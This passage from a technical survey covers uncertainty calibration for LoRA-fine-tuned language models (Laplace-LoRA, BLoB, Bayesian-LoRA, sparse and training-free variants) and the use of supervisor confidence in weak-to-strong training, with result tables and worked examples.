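2. She treats these weights as the peak of a posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. It is proportional to the probability the weights give to the training labels, multiplied by a prior. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for every weight.
3. She approximates the posterior around its peak with a Gaussian. Its covariance is Σ = (*F* + λ*I*)⁻¹, where *F* measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from the peak.
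4. She treats the logits as linear functions of the weights near the peak. A Gaussian over the weights then gives a Gaussian over the logits, centred on the logits of the trained model.
5. She draws many sets of logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities.

For a single weight, the variance in step 3 is 1/(*F* + λ). With λ = 1, a weight that the data determine well (*F* = 99) has a variance of 0.01, and a weight that doesn't affect the training loss (*F* = 0) keeps its prior variance of 1.

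The difficulty is the size of *F*. Yang and colleagues' adapters have about 6 million parameters, so the full matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. They ignore interactions between layers and approximate the block for each adapter matrix by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two smaller ones. An 8 × 4,096 adapter matrix has 32,768 weights, so its block has about a billion entries, while the two factors are 8 × 8 and 4,096 × 4,096. The larger factor is as big as the frozen weight matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid copying, so they store it in low-rank form.

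The developer can choose λ without held-out data by maximising the model evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior.

The method's weakest assumption is that training ends at a peak. Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, so if the model can fit all of its labels, there is no peak at finite weights, and the method treats the point where training stopped as the peak.

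### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose a two-class model gives two inputs the same logit margin of 5, and so the same confidence of 99.3%. For the first input, the margin depends on weights that the data determine well, and its posterior standard deviation is 0.4. For the second, the standard deviation is 4.

For the uncertain input, a draw one standard deviation below the mean has a margin of 1 and a confidence of 73.1%. A draw one standard deviation above has a margin of 9 and a confidence of 99.99%. The two average 86.5%. The high draw can't offset the low one, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Averaging over the whole Gaussian gives 87.3% for this input and still 99.3% for the other.

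A standard approximation shows how this relates to temperature scaling. If the margin has mean *s* and variance *v*, the averaged confidence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi v}{8}}$$

Here τ acts as a temperature that varies by input, 2.70 for the uncertain input and 1.03 for the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, sampling generally worked better than the multiclass version of this formula, which leaves out the covariance between the logits.

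The estimated variance also depends on the size of the logits. In a two-class model, the curvature that a training example contributes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's confidence. This product is 0.09 at 90% confidence but 0.007 at 99.3%. Inflated logits on the training set therefore make the loss flatter and the posterior wider, so Laplace-LoRA can correct them even if a shortage of data didn't cause them.

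### Results on six small question sets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six multiple-choice and true/false tasks, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. They trained rank-8 adapters for 10,000 steps with a batch size of four and computed confidence from the logits of the answer tokens.

The table compares Laplace-LoRA with three simpler ways of averaging predictions, using ECE after 5,000 steps with no held-out data for tuning. Dropout sampling averages ten predictions, each made with randomly chosen units switched off. A checkpoint ensemble averages predictions from the last three saved versions of one model, and a full ensemble averages predictions from three separately fine-tuned adapters.

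| Task | Accuracy, plain | Plain | Dropout | Three checkpoints | Three adapters | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 67.4% | 31.2% | 29.4% | 29.7% | 24.7% | 2.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 27.0% | 21.9% | 7.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 73.4% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 17.9% | 7.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 13.3% | 6.4% |
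| BoolQ | 86.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Laplace-LoRA changed accuracy by at most one point. It reduced the average ECE from 19.8% to 5.1% and the average NLL from 1.76 to 0.60. On the small WinoGrande set, plain fine-tuning had an NLL of 3.15 and Laplace-LoRA had 0.60, compared with 0.69 for guessing between the two options.

The plain models were worst calibrated on the tasks with the least data, as the weight-uncertainty explanation predicts. But every task was trained for the same number of steps, so the model also made more passes through the smaller datasets. By step 5,000 it had gone through ARC-Challenge about 18 times and BoolQ about twice. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of more passes.

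Ensembling three adapters helped much less than Laplace-LoRA, apparently because the adapters agreed on most questions. If each adapter is nearly certain of its answer to a two-option question, their average confidence is close to 100% when they agree and about 67% when one picks the other option. On the small WinoGrande set, the ensemble's mean confidence was about 93%, assuming it was overconfident throughout, so the adapters disagreed on roughly a fifth of the questions. For mean confidence to match the 68% accuracy, they would have had to disagree on nearly all of them. Separate training runs therefore differ far less than Laplace-LoRA's posterior implies. The differences between runs may understate the true uncertainty, since every run adapts the same pretrained model to the same data.

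### Compared with a fitted temperature

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data. They used this held-out set to fit a temperature for the plain model and to choose λ for Laplace-LoRA, and they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

The temperature lowered average ECE from 18.0% to 6.4% and average NLL from 1.42 to 0.60. Laplace-LoRA lowered them to 4.8% and 0.57. The temperature, a single number, thus gave about 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of the six tasks, but the temperature did better on ARC-Challenge (4.6% against 7.5%).

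The temperature may not have been fitted well on the smallest task, whose validation set had just over a hundred examples. ECE there was 12.8% after temperature scaling, compared with 7.8% for Laplace-LoRA. Neither method's probabilities were much use on this task. A model that was right 67% of the time and always 67% confident would have an NLL of 0.63, while the scaled model's was 0.68 and Laplace-LoRA's was 0.66.

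Laplace-LoRA's clearest practical advantage is that it does not need held-out labels. With λ chosen on the training data alone, its average ECE was 5.1%, slightly lower than with temperature scaling, although the two figures come from different checkpoints.

### Whether the baselines stopped early

Yang and colleagues describe the 5,000-step checkpoint as a rough stand-in for early stopping, but 18 passes over a dataset is late to stop. Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy also tends to select a later one than choosing by validation loss. In the second experiment, the plain models had an NLL of 2.75 on the small WinoGrande set and 2.43 on the medium one. Both are far worse than guessing, so a developer who watched validation loss would have rejected those checkpoints.

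The Laplace-LoRA experiments used checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, so even the earliest came after more than three passes over ARC-Challenge. The paper reports that Laplace-LoRA usually improved calibration throughout training, including at the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. But the experiments didn't include a comparison with a model stopped at its lowest validation loss, so the reported gains over plain fine-tuning are probably larger than a developer who stopped training there would see.

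### Methods that learn the uncertainty

Later methods build the uncertainty into training or find other ways to add it afterwards. Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation (BLoB), from 2024, gives every element of the adapter matrix *A* its own mean and standard deviation and trains both. The matrix *B* stays an ordinary matrix. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\mathrm{NLL}] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

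where *q* is the learned distribution over weights and *p* is the prior. The first term averages the loss over random draws of the weights, so it penalises solutions that work only at one exact setting. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* has moved from the prior. It stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero.

The 2026 method *Bayesian-LoRA* uses the same kind of objective with far fewer random numbers. For each adapter matrix, it draws a 9 × 9 random matrix and expands it to full size with learned projections. A normalizing flow, a learned invertible transformation, lets the random numbers follow a distribution other than a Gaussian. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to the plain adapter's 4.48 million.

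The table gives averages over the six tasks with Llama-2-7B. It also includes C-LoRA, which lets the uncertainty depend on the input.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 18.0% | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4% | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 4.8% | 0.57 |
| C-LoRA | 75.3% | 4.9% | 0.58 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 |

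All four Bayesian methods have a lower average ECE than temperature scaling, but by less than two points. Their ECEs are almost the same, and the main difference is that BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA are about two points more accurate than the other two.

The comparison gives Bayesian-LoRA an advantage. It was trained with label smoothing and weight decay both set to 0.1, and label smoothing alone greatly reduced overconfidence in other adapter experiments. Almost all of the paper's figures for plain fine-tuning, dropout, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA match to the last digit those of Yang and colleagues, who used no weight decay. *Bayesian-LoRA* also states that it chose every method's checkpoint by lowest validation NLL, which is hard to reconcile with an NLL of 2.75 for plain fine-tuning.

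One control experiment suggests that label smoothing doesn't explain all of Bayesian-LoRA's calibration gain. With the randomness almost switched off, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 9.77% on OpenBookQA, nearly the same as plain fine-tuning (9.80%), while the full method had 5.7%. If the control run also used label smoothing, smoothing contributed little on that task.

Training settings also changed the results as much as the choice of method did. After an automatic search over learning rate and weight decay, the ECE of Bayesian-LoRA fell from 4.9% to 2.7% on the small WinoGrande set but rose from 3.0% to 7.9% on the medium one. Differences of a point or less between methods in the table therefore mean little.

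### Adding noise or switches to an adapter

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, with no extra training. They scale the noise to have the same size in every direction of weight space that the adapter can reach, so they only need to find one number, the noise level. They use binary search to find the largest level that changes the NLL on a reference dataset, which can be the training set, by no more than 0.3%. They then average predictions over ten noisy copies.

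The idea resembles Laplace-LoRA, since a flat loss tolerates more noise. The developer can also use the adapter's own answers, for instance, instead of true labels. The method had an ECE of 6.5% on ARC-Challenge and 2.4% on ARC-Easy when applied to the mean weights of a BLoB adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Bayesian-LoRA had 3.2% and 1.8%, with slightly lower accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports both sets of results but none for plain fine-tuning or temperature scaling on this model, so it's unclear how much either method improves on them.

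A sparse method from July 2026 puts the uncertainty in the adapter's rank. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the fact that a rank-*r* adapter is a sum of *r* rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, \mathbf{b}_j \mathbf{a}_j$$

Each switch *z*ⱼ is either 0 or 1, and training learns the probability that it is on. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore needs only eight parameters in addition to its 65,536 weights. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the switches so that gradients can pass through. At prediction time, the method averages over ten random settings of the switches.

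Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed rank gives the adapter more capacity than the task needs, which worsens overfitting when data are scarce. They report very good calibration with no loss of accuracy, and better results than dropping pieces of the adapter at a fixed rate. Changing the rank of ordinary adapters usually had a small effect on calibration, which supports the premise only weakly. The averaging could still help even if excess rank doesn't cause the overconfidence.

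### Costs at training and inference

Laplace-LoRA adds little running time or memory use to fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times during a run, running time increased by 2% to 14% and memory use by about 1% to 5%. A developer would normally compute it only once, at the end.

Prediction is more expensive. *Bayesian-LoRA* timed several methods on the medium WinoGrande set and gives their costs relative to a plain adapter.

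| Method | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints | about 1× | 3× |
| Three adapters | 3× | 3× |
| Laplace-LoRA, output layer only | 1.05× | 1.9× |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.12× | 4.4× |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11× | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23× | 2.8× |

BLoB's calibration results above come from ten samples, so they take more compute than the table shows. Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, but it needs held-out labels, which might be more useful for training on the smallest tasks.

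### Data from another source

Confidence that adapts to the input should help most on unfamiliar questions, where a fixed temperature is often too low. After fine-tuning their model on OpenBookQA, Yang and colleagues tested it on the two ARC sets, which contain similar school science questions, and on four MMLU subject areas (computer science, engineering, law and health). The plain model was only 37% to 48% accurate on the MMLU questions. The table shows the average ECE within each group, and the results for the two later methods come from *Bayesian-LoRA*.

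| Method | ARC questions | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 10.4% | 23.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9% | 18.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.3% | 17.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA, output layer only | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| BLoB | 7.5% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 6.7% | 15.2% |

On the ARC questions, Laplace-LoRA's ECE was just over half that of temperature scaling. On the MMLU questions, it was only one point lower, and BLoB did worse than temperature scaling. The ranking on MMLU is uncertain because the ECE of temperature scaling had a standard deviation of five to six points across training runs. All the methods remained poorly calibrated on MMLU. A posterior over adapter weights describes uncertainty about how to fit OpenBookQA, but not the gaps in the frozen model's knowledge of law.

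### Uncertain weights or lower confidence in general

If these methods work because they represent uncertainty about the weights correctly, they should work poorly when the uncertainty is assigned to the wrong weights. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing full Laplace-LoRA with a version that treats only the output layer's adapter as uncertain. Under the full method, almost all the uncertainty in the logits comes from the layers below. With λ chosen from the training data, the output-layer version had too little variance, and its average ECE was 15.8%. Choosing λ on validation data raised the output layer's variance far above what the full method implies, and ECE fell to 5.4%, close to the full method's 4.8%. The variance then works like a temperature, because, as Yang and colleagues conclude, validation tuning can increase it until the predictions fit.

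Averaging can also lower confidence too far. On Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA improved ECE on four tasks but raised it from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy, where the error rate was 10.6%. Because its ECE exceeded its error rate, the treated model must have been underconfident. The same is true of RoBERTa on MRPC, a paraphrase task, where a checkpoint ensemble raised ECE from 8.3% to 17.9% with an error rate of 12.3%. Both models' overconfidence was fairly mild before averaging.

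Most of the gain therefore comes from shrinking logits that are too large, which label smoothing and temperature scaling also do. The small advantage over temperature scaling, about 0.03 in average NLL for Laplace-LoRA, could come from better identifying which answers are doubtful, but poorly fitted temperatures could also explain some of it. Measuring AUROC on the two-option tasks would test this more cleanly, because temperature scaling can't change AUROC there. If averaging over adapters raised AUROC, the spread of plausible weights would contain information about mistakes that the trained model's own logits lack.

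## Using a small supervisor's probabilities as labels

A classifier's probabilities can also be used to train another model. In weak-to-strong training, a small fine-tuned model (the weak supervisor) labels a set of examples, and a larger, more capable model (the student) trains on those labels. Researchers use this set-up to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. The supervisor's probabilities can serve as soft labels or determine which labels the student trains on, and overconfidence affects these two uses differently.

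### How the weak labels are made

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Most of their tests used 22 text classification datasets, which they converted to two classes of about equal size.

1. They split the data in half and kept examples that share a question or a premise in the same half.
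2. They fine-tuned the supervisor for two epochs on the true labels of the first half.
3. They ran the supervisor on the second half and stored its class probabilities as weak labels.
4. They fine-tuned the student on the second half with the weak labels, stopping when its agreement with weak labels on held-out examples was highest.
5. They fine-tuned another copy of the student on true labels, to show the best accuracy it could reach.

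Splitting the data makes the supervisor's confidence more informative. A supervisor that has fitted its training labels is right, and nearly certain, on almost all of those examples. If it labelled the same half, its labels would be close to copies of the true ones, and its confidence would be a poor guide to which examples are hard for it. On the second half, which it was not trained on, it makes its ordinary mistakes.

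Because both halves of the data come from the same source, a developer could leave part of the first half out of the supervisor's training, fit a temperature on that part, and expect the temperature to suit the second half too.

Burns and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between a supervisor and a student trained on true labels is recovered by a student trained on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student trained on its labels 80%, and the student trained on true labels 90%, half of the gap is recovered. Students trained on a supervisor's labels almost always did better than the supervisor. On the text tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

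Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, but they give no ECE. Their supervisors were trained for only two epochs, and the encoders that Desai and Durrett fine-tuned for up to three epochs on large datasets had a low in-domain ECE. But language models with adapters, trained on a few thousand questions, were often almost certain of every answer, so a developer can't assume that a small supervisor will be calibrated.

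### The confidence loss

A student that reproduces its weak labels also reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues added the student's own opinion to the training target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat{f}$$

Here *f*_w is the supervisor's probability for class 1, and *f̂* is the student's current prediction, converted to 0 or 1. The cut-off moves so that exactly half of each training batch counts as class 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

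Suppose the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 99.3% and a large student predicts class 0. The supervisor's label has only a quarter of the weight, so the target for class 1 is 0.25 × 99.3%, or 24.8%, and the student keeps its own answer. If the supervisor's confidence were 94.4%, the target would be 23.6%, so the supervisor's overconfidence hardly matters here.

When the student and supervisor predict the same class, the student's target probability for that class is 99.8% if the supervisor's confidence is 99.3%, and 98.6% if it is 94.4%. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student towards certainty even if the supervisor is calibrated, so it could make the student overconfident. But it also improved accuracy, raising the median share of the accuracy gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

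### A thousand labels before and after scaling

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 two-class examples, with the following margins and accuracy.

| Logit margin | Labels | Right | Raw confidence | Confidence at *T* = 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 95% | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 200 | 70% | 88.1% | 75.6% |

Overall, 90% of the labels are right, but the supervisor's mean confidence is 97.1%. A temperature of 1.77 gives the lowest NLL on examples with this mixture.

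A developer who wants to train only on reliable labels might keep those with a confidence of at least 85%. Before scaling, this cut-off keeps all 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. After scaling, it keeps only the 800 labels with the larger margin, of which 40 are wrong.

If she keeps the most confident 80% instead, she gets the same 800 labels with or without scaling, because temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking in a two-class task. She could also get them by raising the cut-off on the raw probabilities to 95.6%. Overconfidence therefore harms the selection only if she assumes the cut-off is the minimum chance that a label she keeps is correct.

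Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Because they selected by rank, rescaling the probabilities would not have changed which examples they kept. The selection helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but it stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Discarding doubtful labels also loses useful data, because even the 200 labels with the smaller margin are right 70% of the time, and they probably belong to harder examples that the student also needs to learn.

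Soft labels do change with *T*. When the student predicts 50%, the loss gradient on its margin has size 0.493 for a label with margin 5 (99.3% minus 50%) and 0.381 for a label with margin 2. After scaling, these fall to 0.444 and 0.256, so the less confident label's gradient drops from 77% to 58% of the more confident one's. If the student copied the labels exactly, its NLL against the true classes would be 0.351 with the raw labels and 0.283 with the scaled ones.

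But scaling can't identify the 40 confident mistakes. It raises the probability of the true class on those examples only from 0.7% to 5.6%. If the developer uses hard labels, scaling doesn't change them.

### Whether the student inherits the supervisor's calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student's calibration depends on the supervisor's calibration and on the disagreement between the two models. For two classes, their theorem amounts to

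$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

where ECE is computed without bins and *d* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. Training on soft labels minimises *d*.

The inequality doesn't hold in general. Suppose two classes are equally common and a supervisor gives each 50% on every example, so it is calibrated. If a student gives the true class 51% every time, its probabilities are so close to the supervisor's that its ECE should be at most 1.4% under the inequality. But the student is always right with 51% confidence, so its ECE is 49%. A slight change in probabilities can therefore cause a large change in ECE, but it causes only a small change in the smooth calibration error if that measure's weighting functions vary slowly with the predicted probability. For two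 classes, the smooth calibration error then differs between the models by at most twice the average gap between their probabilities.

In weak-to-strong training, the student is supposed to become more accurate than its supervisor, so copying even a calibrated supervisor's confidence can leave it underconfident. If the supervisor gives 70% confidence to every answer, and the student copies that confidence but is right 85% of the time, the student is underconfident by 15 points. An overconfident supervisor with the same accuracy that gave 85% would, by luck, have produced a calibrated student.

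Yao and colleagues also trained small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They used 4,000 examples to fine-tune the supervisors, another 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As supervisor size increased, the students' ECE first fell and then rose.

As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy and ECE both moved towards the supervisor's values. For the students of Pythia-70M, whose own ECE was 4.9%, longer training improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Longer training on one-hot labels usually has the opposite effect, because the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, which isn't the case with soft labels. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, whose accuracy was 90.95%. The experiments cover one dataset, and the ECE figures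 don't show whether the students were overconfident or underconfident.

### Deciding which labels to trust

The student may answer some questions better than its supervisor does. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. For this they used true labels from another dataset, the school science questions of ARC. If the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

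The adjustment averages each weak label with the mean label of its neighbours, giving the weak label 90% of the weight and the neighbours 10%. A weak label of 99.3% whose neighbours average 40% becomes 93.4%. This works somewhat like a temperature that varies by example, and it lowers confidence most where the supervisor's label conflicts with its labels for similar questions.

The table gives accuracy with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a text (CosmosQA).

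| Training of the student | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervisor's accuracy) | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Weak labels, plus the ARC task without selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Selective training | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On all three datasets, selective training was the most accurate method that used weak labels. But learning the ARC task without using the estimates to choose labels gave between a third and three-quarters of the gain over plain weak labels. The ordinary weak-to-strong students had no extra task with true labels. On BoolQ, a student trained on weak labels with a different loss function also reached 83.3%.

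The cut-off is fixed at 0.8, so an overconfident estimate would make the student trust too many of its own answers. Lang and colleagues tested how well the estimate ranks questions, which doesn't show whether an estimate of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right.

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used calibrated confidence to find wrong labels in existing datasets. They flagged a label if two models both disagreed with it with high confidence. On ImageNet, this flagged 994 labels that an older confidence-based method had missed, and human annotators judged about two-thirds of those they checked to be wrong. Lowering the confidence cut-off flagged more labels, but a smaller share of them were wrong.

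The cut-off keeps a fixed number of equally filled confidence bins. It therefore depends mainly on how the labels rank by confidence, so temperature scaling should have little effect on which ones it flags. It also relies on two strong models to check labels that are mostly right. Weak labels contain many more mistakes, and a student that has already trained on them may repeat those mistakes instead of flagging them.

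### Combining several supervisors

A developer who has several supervisors can compare their answers. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five supervisors of about a billion parameters each on 5,000 SciQ examples, and their accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. These supervisors then labelled another 5,000 examples for a student with 7.7 billion parameters. The student reached 89.8% accuracy when trained on true labels instead.

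In the Bayesian method, the student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. Each supervisor contributes a loss for every class, weighted by the probability it gives that class, so an overconfident supervisor puts almost all its weight on one answer. The main part of the loss for class *k* is

$$\ln \alpha_0 - \ln \alpha_k = -\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

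where the α's are the parameters of the distribution and α₀ is their sum. This is ordinary cross-entropy on the distribution's mean, so the method differs from simply averaging the supervisors' losses only in an added penalty, which pulls the distribution towards uncertainty when it favours the wrong class.

The results fit this interpretation. The table gives the student's accuracy, averaged over three runs. FlyingSquid, an earlier method, estimates each supervisor's accuracy without true labels, using how the supervisors' answers relate to one another.

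| Loss | Best single supervisor | Five, averaged losses | Five, FlyingSquid | Five, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| With the confidence loss | 84.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 86.6% |

With weak labels only, combining five supervisors was no better than using the best one. The Bayesian method helped only when combined with the confidence loss, which beat the other combinations by about one point. Results varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points between runs.

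The supervisors that Cui and colleagues tested share many mistakes, which limits how much averaging can correct. Any two of them agreed on about 75% of the test examples, whereas two models that are each 71% accurate would agree on only 59% of two-class examples if their mistakes were independent. Cui and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the models' mistakes are different enough to complement each other.

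### Harder data and no true labels

All these classification experiments took the weak labels from the same dataset as the supervisor's training data. In the case that motivates the research, however, the student works on problems harder than any the supervisor learned from. BERT and RoBERTa had an ECE of at most 2.7% in-domain but as much as 12.6% out-of-domain.

Suppose the developer uses the supervisor of the 1,000 examples on harder data, where its margins stay the same but its accuracy falls to 80% on the first group and 55% on the second. The old temperature of 1.77 still gives confidences of 94.4% and 75.6%, now too high by 14 and 21 points. The best temperature would be about 3.7, but the developer can't find it without true labels. Her 85% cut-off still keeps 800 labels, but one in five of them is now wrong.

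Keeping the top 80% still selects the better group, but doesn't show how good that group is. The ranking can also get worse when the data changes. Hao and colleagues used a small image model's confidence to decide which images to send to a larger model. Averaged over all budgets, this recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the models on ordinary ImageNet images, but only 54% on images with heavy artificial fog, where random routing would recover 50%. Lang and colleagues' estimate of what the student knows, trained on ARC, had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48, no better than chance, on the math problems in GSM8K.

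Other models' answers are a poor substitute for true labels in fitting *T*. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so a supervisor's temperature would be too low if it were fitted to its student's answers. Agreement among supervisors can also overstate their accuracy. If a developer assumed that Cui and colleagues' supervisors made independent mistakes, their 75% agreement would imply an accuracy of 85%, but their true average was 71%. FlyingSquid can also model correlations between supervisors, which should reduce this error, but the developer can't check whether it has without true labels.

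The damage from wrong labels also depends on whether the student can predict the mistakes. In a test on SciQ, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's features. When the supervisor used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and was hardly more accurate. When they spread the same number of mistakes at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. A supervisor on unfamiliar data is likely to fail in regular ways, such as on every question that needs a skill it lacks. Lowering its confidence enough on those questions would weaken the wrong labels, but a single temperature lowers confidence on the easy questions too.

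A developer could avoid weak labels on hard data by training the student only on easy examples with reliable labels. Burns and colleagues tried this with true labels. Chess models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning. On text tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy even when the number of training examples stayed the same, although large models trained on easy examples often did well.
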